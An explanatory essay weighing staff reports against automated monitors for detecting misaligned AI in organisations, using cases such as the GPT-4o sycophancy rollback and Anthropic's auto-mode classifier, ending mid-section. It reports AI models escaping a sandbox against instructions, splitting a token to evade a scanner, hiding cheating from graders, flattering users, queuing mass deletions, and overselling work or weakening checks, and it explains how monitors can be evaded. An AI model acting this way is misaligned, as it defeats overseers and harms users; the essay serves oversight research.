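# Whether staff or automated monitors are better at detecting misaligned AI systems in the organisations that use them

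## What staff and automated monitors each look for

Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, banks use them to screen loan applications, and AI developers use their own models to write and run code. These organisations are all *deployers*, meaning that they use AI systems in their own work. A deployer can detect unwanted behaviour by a system in two ways. In *staff detection*, a person who works with or around the system notices a problem and reports it. An *automated monitor* is software, often itself an AI model, that reads the system's outputs, actions or logs and raises alerts. People disagree about which works better, and about what "better" should mean.

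Many of the systems at issue are *agents*, which pursue a task over many steps instead of just answering a question as a chatbot does. They run code, browse or send messages, sometimes for days, and leave a long record of their actions (a transcript, or trajectory) that few people will ever read in full.

### What counts as misalignment

Misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that departs from what the organisation using it intends, even if the system meets its measured targets. Much of the technical literature defines it more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats misalignment as a property of the system itself, separate from the setting in which it works. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)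 collects definitions based on goals and on behaviour, and finds that all of them involve something unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. A hospital manager can use the behavioural definition because she can see what a system does but cannot inspect its goals. That definition also covers cases where the system has stayed the same but its surroundings have changed.

The weak point of any such definition is the word "intends". Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that it may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, almost anything can be called unintended. He proposes specifying the intention beforehand and judging the system against that. Harm is a poor guide to misalignment, since an aligned system can cause harm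 by accident and a misaligned one may cause none.

But people can have an intention beforehand without writing it down. No hospital lists every way a summary of a consultation might mislead the next doctor. An *unspecified failure* is a kind of failure for which nobody has written a test, metric or monitoring instruction, and much of the debate over whether staff or monitors are better at detecting misalignment is about these failures.

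Deployers encounter three main forms of misalignment. The simplest is an agent overstepping its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then opened the pull request. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which models under test got into other companies' systems, is another example. OpenAI called those actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

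A system can also meet its *proxy metric*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, while undermining that goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a car that should "drive safely and comfortably" but learns by imitating human drivers, and notes that improvement on the proxy can come at the expense of the true objective. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but did not make the answers more accurate, so the evaluators' scores alone would have suggested progress.

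Another problem is drift, where behaviour stops fitting as circumstances change. The same report describes a laboratory case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in one place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, though nothing in the agent had changed. The model itself can also change. Gavin Aydelotte, whose company sells tests of AI models, told Glinska (2026), in *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, that behaviour can shift between versions without notice. Sometimes the agent's job grows. Chetan Arora of Monash University described to The Indian Express an agent that gains access to one tool after another while nobody reassesses whether its original task still requires them.

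### The observers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. Its daily users are the radiologists and emergency clinicians who see its output while deciding how to treat a patient. Assigned reviewers, such as the clinical safety officer who watches for drift across many patients, check the tool as part of their job. Domain experts, such as the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, can recognise a correct answer but see only some of the cases. One person can hold several of these roles. The paper uses "oversight" only for deliberate, assigned activity. Staff detection also includes a clinician with no oversight duties who mentions that the tool has recently been behaving oddly.

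People outside the organisation, such as patients, loan applicants, their families and other members of the public, also notice problems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes standing channels that collect these people's reports and look for patterns in them, because many similar bad experiences may be much stronger evidence about a system than one. The paper opens with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew after users complained online. It also acknowledges that social media favours funny or inflammatory complaints and overlooks failures that affect a small share of users. An outsider's complaint becomes a warning inside the organisation only when an employee or a monitor picks it up.

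Automated monitors, like staff, differ in what they look for. The simplest apply fixed rules, such as flagging a particular sequence of actions or blocking a particular string of characters. OpenAI used a scanner of this kind to block a model from using an authentication token (in effect a password). The model split the token into two fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete token never appeared in one piece. Statistical dashboards track aggregates and warn when error rates or the spread of outputs leave their expected range. They can show that something has changed across a thousand patients without showing which patient to worry about. The newest type is an AI model that reads transcripts and judges them against written instructions. OpenAI built one after the token incident to follow a whole session, because each step in such a sequence can look acceptable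 on its own.

All of these checks depend on someone having specified what the system is allowed to do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Arora told The Indian Express, and he thinks many organisations have left that boundary vague.

### From exposure to action

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem. Cues must be available, the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly, and someone must then have the authority and means to intervene. In an organisation with more than one person, this becomes five steps: an observer must encounter the problem, recognise it and report it, someone with authority must believe the report, and someone must act.

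Suppose the scan-reading tool begins to miss small bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner.

- **Exposure.** If the radiologist opens only the scans that the tool has flagged, she never meets the ones it missed, and no amount of skill will help her. A monitor has the same difficulty with an agent that edits its own activity logs, which Arora lists among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss.
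- **Recognition.** She sees a faint bleed on a scan that the tool passed as clear, and has to trust her own eyes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, works against her. For a monitor, recognition depends on its rules, its thresholds or the instructions that its designers gave it.
- **Reporting.** She can correct this patient's report and get on with her shift, which protects the patient and leaves the tool as it was. *Escalation* means passing the warning to someone with the authority to stop or change the system.
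- **Belief.** The safety officer has to accept that one radiologist's complaint points to a pattern. Alerts from software face the same test, since a human reviewer may look at a correct alert and wrongly clear it, a failure that The Indian Express reports from the work of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.
- **Action.** In the example that Gaube and colleagues give, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor.

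Organisations can have the people in place and still fail at the end. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. Its suggested test is whether reviewers have in fact been able to alter outcomes. Means can be missing too. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, which ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reported, only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. (The survey comes from a security vendor with an interest in the answer.)

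If a real problem has an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, and the chances are independent, about 33% of real problems lead to action (0.8 to the fifth power). Perfect recognition would raise that to only 41%.

### Coverage, recall, precision and delay

*Coverage* is the share of a system's activity that a person or monitor examines. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the person or monitor catches, and *precision* is the share of their reports or alerts that identify real problems. *Delay* is the time between the misbehaviour and its detection.

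Suppose a bank's AI system handles 10,000 loan applications in a month and mishandles 100. Staff review 500 at random, which would include about five of the mishandled ones. They catch four and wrongly flag one sound decision. An automated monitor checks all 10,000 and raises 300 alerts, 60 of them correct.

| | Reviewers | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 100% |
| Recall | 4% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 20% |

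With random sampling, recall (the share of bad cases caught) is coverage times the share of problems that the reviewer recognises. Reviewers who read 5% of the files and recognise 80% of the problems in them will therefore catch about 4% of the bad cases, and even perfect reviewers would catch only about 5%. Staff who know where to look can catch more. If one fault causes 100 bad decisions, the reviewers have about a 98% chance of recognising at least one of them, which may be enough to expose the fault. If an agent commits a single damaging act, their chance of catching it is 4%. Low coverage therefore matters much less for a repeated error than for a one-off event like the stray pull request.

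Recall is also hard to measure because nobody knows how many real failures there were to find. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore write transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take, and check whether their monitors flag them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* objects that Anthropic publishes how often monitors flag these planted transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI observes that this is weak evidence for the monitor if employees catch only the obvious cases.

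How soon a monitor can detect a problem depends on its design. Some monitors check an action before the agent carries it out. Others, which GovAI calls offline, read the record afterwards, when a correct alert can limit further damage but cannot prevent the action. Many ordinary deployers also have much less coverage than the monitor in the table. In the survey that ITPro reported, only 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome.

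### Mixed channels and three positions

Few deployers rely only on people or only on software. Most of the monitors above refer what they find to a person. At OpenAI and Anthropic, human reviewers judge what the offline monitors flag, and OpenAI's session monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who may resume it if the alarm was false. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes fixed rules that sorted failures by severity, left 10,210 findings to automated monitoring and sent 243 to human investigators. People also often notice problems on a dashboard or in a log that software compiled. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends combining automated alerts on agents' trajectories, regular inspection of a sample by domain experts, and user reports that staff match to the relevant trajectories.

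It is sometimes hard to say whether a person or an automated monitor detected a failure. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then determine whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models. In one, a user asked in ambiguous terms for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The assistant wrote code that removed entire rows, and the user ran it and lost everything. The user recognised the failure, and the software found the user's complaint by searching millions of conversations.

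There are three main positions in the remaining dispute about where an organisation should put its effort and trust. The first is that people with domain knowledge, and enough standing for colleagues to listen to them, catch failures that analytics miss. The second is that automated monitors catch far more, because software can read all of a system's activity and staff can read only a small part of it. The third is that what the organisation does with a warning matters more than whether a person or a program raised it.

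## The case that staff notice what monitors miss

The argument for relying on staff is mostly about unspecified failures. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. An organisation never writes down everything it wants from a system.
2. People who know the work carry the unwritten part in their heads.
3. They also see consequences of the system's behaviour that never appear in its logs.
4. So they can recognise a failure that nobody thought to test for.
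5. If a colleague with standing thinks something is wrong, others will listen, even when she can't yet say what it is.

In *How does your organization know it's wrong — when AI does the knowing?*, Charley Johnson, who advises organisations on AI, argues that organisations should treat a reader's feeling that an AI-generated analysis is off as an important signal, even if the reader can't yet say why. *Do Your Employees Know They're Working Alongside AI Agents?*, a trade article by the journalist David Rice for People Managing People, describes employees as the "primary error-detection layer" for any agent that works in their area.

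Two technical commentators make a narrower version of this case, about the companies that build models, in response to the same episode at OpenAI. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, observes that researchers and engineers almost instinctively trust measurements over gut checks, and so come to believe that their measurements are complete. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the OpenAI post of the same name, thinks the company's biggest mistake was to put the results of automated tests above the judgement of its human testers.

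### Knowledge that never reached the computers

Johnson takes his main example from the sociologist Shoshana Zuboff, who spent years in the 1980s watching experienced operators in pulp mills. One operator judged the pulp by chewing it. When the mills computerised and moved the operators into control rooms, some sneaked back to the mill floor to touch the equipment because they didn't trust the screens. The computers had never captured their expertise. An operator who suspected that a temperature reading was wrong could check it by touching the pipe.

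People who read AI-generated analysis often have no independent way to check it. Johnson points out that checking may mean asking the AI again, or asking a colleague whose idea of good work comes from months of reading AI output. If so, using the system wears away the skill that the argument depends on. He suggests withholding the AI's output on a random sample of the work, perhaps one case in ten, and having people do those cases unaided. This keeps them in practice and gives the organisation independent judgments to compare with the assisted ones.

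A reader who replied to Johnson doubted that an occasional unaided case would be enough. Staff who have good hunches today, the reader argued, learned the work before the tools arrived. Analysts who start next year will read AI output from their first day, so they will never acquire the skill that unaided cases are meant to exercise. On this view, only the current generation of staff has the unwritten knowledge that the argument depends on.

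Zuboff's operators show that people can know things about their work that nobody has recorded. But Johnson doesn't report how often the screens were wrong when the operators distrusted them, so it is hard to tell whether the operators had good judgment or just disliked new equipment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o case is better documented, because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistake. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

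The fault came from training. OpenAI shapes its chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the weight given to each affects the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that the chatbot too easily learned to get high predicted ratings.

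Before launch the update went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks and expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers use the model at length and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
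| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| A/B tests | A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

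*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful, and one that staff called HH won the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

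OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results and contented users against the misgivings of a few experts, and it decided to launch. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day, and users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more serious examples. In one, a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot began its reply by saying it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

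By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed. It promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the review process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

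Although OpenAI does not say so explicitly, the A/B test's measures help to explain why it failed. They included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on ratings of that kind. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval. The expert testers judged the model against their own sense of how ChatGPT ought to behave, which the training had not changed. That independence, more than any special sensitivity, may explain what they noticed.

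### What the testers' hunch was worth

Accounts differ on how much the testers knew about the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

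Both accounts could be true, if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but the word never reached the formal test results. Neither account should be relied on heavily, because OpenAI was explaining its own error and some of the Times's sources were anonymous. The difference still matters for the argument. If OpenAI is right, the testers had a vague unease and someone would have had to delay a launch because of it, whereas if the employees are right, the testers had diagnosed the problem correctly in time and the company chose to rely on its numbers instead.

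OpenAI had also written this goal down. The Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, includes a rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. So GPT-4o is weak evidence that organisations can't put their goals into words. OpenAI had stated its goal but had no test for it, and a competent engineer could have written one. Lambert identifies a part of the problem that looks harder. ChatGPT's memory makes the model behave somewhat differently for each user, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. To test for that, a company would need to invent users who cover the whole range of normal use, which Lambert thinks is almost impossible.

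The rollback raises another difficulty, because the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI chose this version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Users had therefore been exposed to a milder form of the fault for weeks. Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report what the expert testers thought of GG. The testers may have missed the fault, or they may have objected and been overruled that time too.

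Testers' hunches can also be false alarms, and nobody has published how often testers at OpenAI or any other developer feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. People remember the GPT-4o hunch because the launch went badly. Lambert, who sides with the testers, admits that odd-feeling models are common, that it can be very hard to pin down what is wrong with one, and that you can talk yourself into believing a model is good or bad.

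The missing false-alarm rate makes a large difference. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about 35 and be right about eight of them, which is a precision of 23%. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the sound updates, their precision rises to 64%. A company could reasonably delay a launch when testers with 64% precision feel uneasy, but it would soon lose patience with testers who were right only 23% of the time.

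Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one suspicion at OpenAI that was later tested. In 2024 the company gave ChatGPT a more humanlike voice, and outside testers began thanking it more often and telling it "I'll miss you". The new voice prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being, which it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that the voice made no difference and that the people who fared worst on average were those who used ChatGPT the most. The worry was wrong about the cause but still led to a useful finding, a benefit that would be left out of a count of right and wrong hunches.

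### Consequences outside the logs

Mike Rolfe, a vice-president at Outbuild, a maker of construction scheduling software, told People Managing People that his company had deployed an agent to help the staff who look after existing customers. It monitored accounts, drafted reports on which customers might not renew, and booked calls on the staff's behalf. Most of the team did not know about it, though leadership did. One employee found out during a call, when the customer mentioned a meeting the employee had never set up.

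A monitor reading the agent's log would presumably have found a booking that went through without error. But the person whose name was on the invitation knew nothing about it, and this came out when two people talked. Rolfe now requires that anyone whose name is attached to an agent's action know about it beforehand.

The story also shows a weakness in the case for staff. For some time before that call, the team had been working alongside an agent they could not have overseen. This seems to be common. The same article cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 82% of enterprises had discovered agents in their systems within the past year that they had not known about.

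A larger dispute of this kind took place at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which began using an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where appropriate. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which cites the Australian Financial Review.

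The staff answering the phones disagreed, telling their union that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

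The bank reversed the job cuts on 21 August, after what *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes as a three-week "review". It told Information Age that its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*). That statement does not mention calls, but the union says management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months, and the Financial Review also reported that the bank had conceded a rise in calls. The chairman, Paul O'Malley, told shareholders "We made a mistake" at the annual meeting in October 2025 (Rose, *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*).

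Staff were right about something important here, and the bank's own analysis was wrong. It is less clear that they had knowledge that comes only from doing the work, which is what the argument is about. The evidence wasn't in the voice bot's logs, but it was in the bank's other records, since a call centre can count its calls and overtime goes through payroll. A manager who had looked at the call counts and the overtime might have reached the same view without relying on anyone's experience of the work.

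None of these reports gives the call counts, and the two claims may not conflict. The bot could have been saving 2,000 calls a week while total calls rose for some other reason. Staff can see a queue getting longer, but not how long it would have been without the bot. Their jobs were also at stake, which gave them good reason to look closely but also a reason to blame the bot.

There was also no evidence that the bot misbehaved. It may have sorted callers exactly as the bank intended, in which case managers drew the wrong conclusion from its results.

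The bank has since pressed on with automation. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 its separate text chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee, and that an outsourcing firm had reportedly cut hundreds of chat support jobs as AI took over more of the work. The staff's warning in 2025 was about one bot in its first weeks, and it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about what such systems can do. (The nine-in-ten figure is a proxy metric too. A conversation can end without an employee because the customer got an answer or because the customer gave up.)

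One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, whom the bank had tried to make redundant after 25 years. She had spent the last few of those years writing scripts and testing answers to teach another of its chatbots, Bumblebee, how to respond to customers. That work probably made her as well placed as anyone to notice when a customer service bot was going wrong.

### Whether standing helps

OpenAI's testers had about as much standing as an organisation can give. They were experienced designers, the company had made their judgment a formal part of its review, and their concern reached the decision-makers, who overruled them. At the Commonwealth Bank, the call-centre staff had little standing as individuals, and the bank reversed its decision only after their union took it to a tribunal. On this evidence, the claim that colleagues will take a vague concern seriously is the weakest of the five premises,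 even without counting the many staff elsewhere whose warnings had no effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report one instance that supports this claim. In March 2025, before the HH update, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded them to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this first got the new behaviour "on our radar". The emails contained no metric or diagnosis, and Altman's position as head of the company surely helped them get attention. OpenAI still released HH the following month.

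Johnson thinks deferring to the machine is rational for most employees, because nobody blames them for going along with the AI and they alone answer for overruling it. He wants organisations to give people a routine way to report, in their own words, that something doesn't feel right, without having to justify the feeling or reach any threshold of confidence. He would also keep AI from summarising the reports, so that the check doesn't pass through the AI. He accepts that a single hunch is noise, but the same hunch from thirty people in different parts of an organisation is stronger evidence of a problem. The organisation can only spot that pattern if it writes the hunches down.

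That would also help with the missing false-alarm rate. A company that logged every hunch and what later happened would find out within a year or two which staff to listen to. Johnson doesn't propose this use, and scoring people on their hunches might well discourage them from reporting any.

A reporting channel also needs someone to receive the reports. Steven Betito, chief operating officer of the technology firm Elestio, told People Managing People that his company had introduced every agent to its staff openly and given each one a documented role. For the first few months it had no formal escalation route, and agents' work sometimes went live without a clear human reviewer. Elestio now requires a named person to approve any action above a set threshold.

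### Failures that users and practitioners found

Research on how people find faults in AI systems predates ChatGPT. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Holstein and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people in industry about what they needed to make their systems fairer. *WeAudit* (2025) summarises research in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that developers had missed. The users drew on their own experience, built on one another's discoveries, and tested their guesses about what the system was doing. For instance, a woman who notices that an image generator draws every nurse as female can ask it for surgeons, and others can try the professions they know.

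Such findings are hard to get into a form that developers can use. *WeAudit* describes a study of what 11 users and seven industry practitioners needed, and a tool, built afterwards, that lets users investigate a system together and report what they find.

Testing a model by feel is now common, at least among technical users. In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of respondents said they had judged a model by trying their own prompts or tasks on it. Most often they gave it work from their own jobs or compared different models' answers side by side, and they perceived a gap between benchmark scores and their experience. This supports the claim that people look for things the standard tests leave out, but it doesn't establish that they judge those things correctly.

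*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to persist. In many chatbot audits, a researcher writes prompts to imitate a user and reads the replies, starting afresh each time. A real user may have months of history with the system that shapes its replies, and these audits can miss harms that develop over that time. Other methods consult affected communities, but may do so only while the system is being designed and not once it is in use.

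The GPT-4o episode fits this well, although the users in the A/B test liked HH. Within a day or so of the launch, other users were complaining loudly about it. This is probably partly because, among hundreds of millions of users, some will be quick to spot flattery and say so in public. But OpenAI also added up the first group's ratings and visits, while it read what the second group wrote. It can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a user got good advice or enjoyed a compliment, but it usually can from a written complaint.

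Employees can find such failures early too. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, became alarmed that emotionally vulnerable people were confiding in Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology. She asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues agreed that the app was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users had been foreseen.

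Cases like these show that people sometimes find failures that tests miss, but they don't show what share of failures people catch. OpenAI's history gives some idea of how many failures may go unnoticed. In early 2025 its investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody had told the team to look for psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Emails and public complaints alerted the company to the problem but did not reveal its size. Later that year its safety staff analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

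## The case that automated monitors detect more

Nobody looks at most of what an AI agent does, but automated monitors can read all of it and apply the same criteria to every transcript. Fear of annoying a manager or losing a job can't stop a monitor from raising an alert, though it can affect the people who receive the alert. Monitors can also check things that colleagues and customers wouldn't see, such as a command run at three in the morning or the reasoning a model wrote before acting. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders and were highly explicit about this in their written reasoning. Someone who saw only the finished work would have had little evidence of it.

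### How a model judges a transcript

A transcript monitor is usually a general-purpose language model with long instructions. The deployer gives it the record of a session (the user's requests, the agent's commands and often the agent's reasoning) and written criteria that define the unwanted behaviour, list exceptions and may include worked examples. The model returns a verdict, often with a severity rating and the passages that support it. Other software then sorts the verdicts. It may drop the mild ones, send flagged cases to a second model and pass the worst to a human reviewer.

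Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated monitor that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a model called the classifier decides instead. It has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending data outside the organisation, disabling logs and skipping a review. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

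The classifier works in two stages. The first gives just a yes or no, and Anthropic instructs it to err towards blocking. The second runs only on actions the first flagged, and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
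|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removed nearly all the false alarms but more than doubled the share of real problems that were missed. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because there were only 52 cases. Any deployer who adds a second check to reduce false alarms faces a similar tradeoff.

### Ten million sessions

Suppose a deployer's agents run 10 million sessions in a year and misbehave in 1,000 of them. A monitor reads every session, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will catch 900 bad sessions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 8% of its flags will be correct. Staff examine 2% of the sessions and report a quarter of the bad ones they see. They will see about 20 bad sessions and report five.

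At a precision of 8%, reviewers will find a bad session in about one of every 12 alerts they open, against one in 10,000 if they opened sessions at random. Even if they wrongly dismissed nine out of ten correct alerts, they would still find 90 bad sessions, compared with the staff's five.

A few reports may still be enough to expose a repeated failure, though, as with the bank's mishandled loan applications. The chance that staff report a given bad session is 0.5% (2% times 25%), so the chance that they report at least one of *n* bad sessions is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This is 99% for a failure that occurs 1,000 times and about 10% for one that occurs 20 times.

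| Failure | Monitor | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sessions, criteria cover it | Catches 900 | About 5 reports; 99% chance of at least one |
| 20 sessions, criteria cover it | Catches 18 | 10% chance of at least one report |
| 1,000 sessions, unspecified | May catch none | About 5 reports; 99% chance of at least one |
| 20 sessions, unspecified | May catch none | 10% chance of at least one report |

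The case for monitors is therefore strongest for rare failures that somebody has thought to describe, and weakest for common ones that nobody has.

The staff percentages rest on an assumption of independence, meaning that every bad session has the same chance of being reported, whatever happened to the others. This assumption easily fails in real organisations. Suppose 50 teams of equal size use the agent, staff read every session from one team and none from the rest, and all 1,000 bad sessions come from a single team. Staff still make five reports on average, but they now have a 2% chance of making about 250 reports and a 98% chance of making none.

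Staff can also all fail to recognise the same kinds of failure. If they always recognise one kind in four and never the other three, their chance of reporting a given common failure is about 25%, not 99%. Staff can also influence each other in ways that help detection, since one report may prompt colleagues to start looking.

The monitor's errors are also concentrated in particular kinds of failure, probably more than those of a varied group of people, because the same model applies the same instructions every time. A monitor with 90% recall might catch nine kinds of failure every time and never catch the tenth.

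### People and software on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human and automated review on the same task. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one request showed the text of a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what.

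The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Only six of the commands that the testers refused got past the classifier, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This is a large gap, and flaws in the study are unlikely to account for all of it. But the study comes from the company that sells the product, and clearly dangerous commands are the kind of failure that the classifier's rules describe. The testers also weren't working on their own code. A database administrator watching an agent work on her own database would probably do better. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of requests to run something but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests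 that they pay more attention when deciding what they want done.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

The speed of automated monitors matters most when damage can't be undone. During a long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer reading the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent the loss.

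### What judges found in 8,600 coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (2026) is a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Researchers ran AI judges over 8,600 transcripts, some from this dataset and some from their own use of coding agents. They looked for "overselling", where the agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a check on its work without permission.

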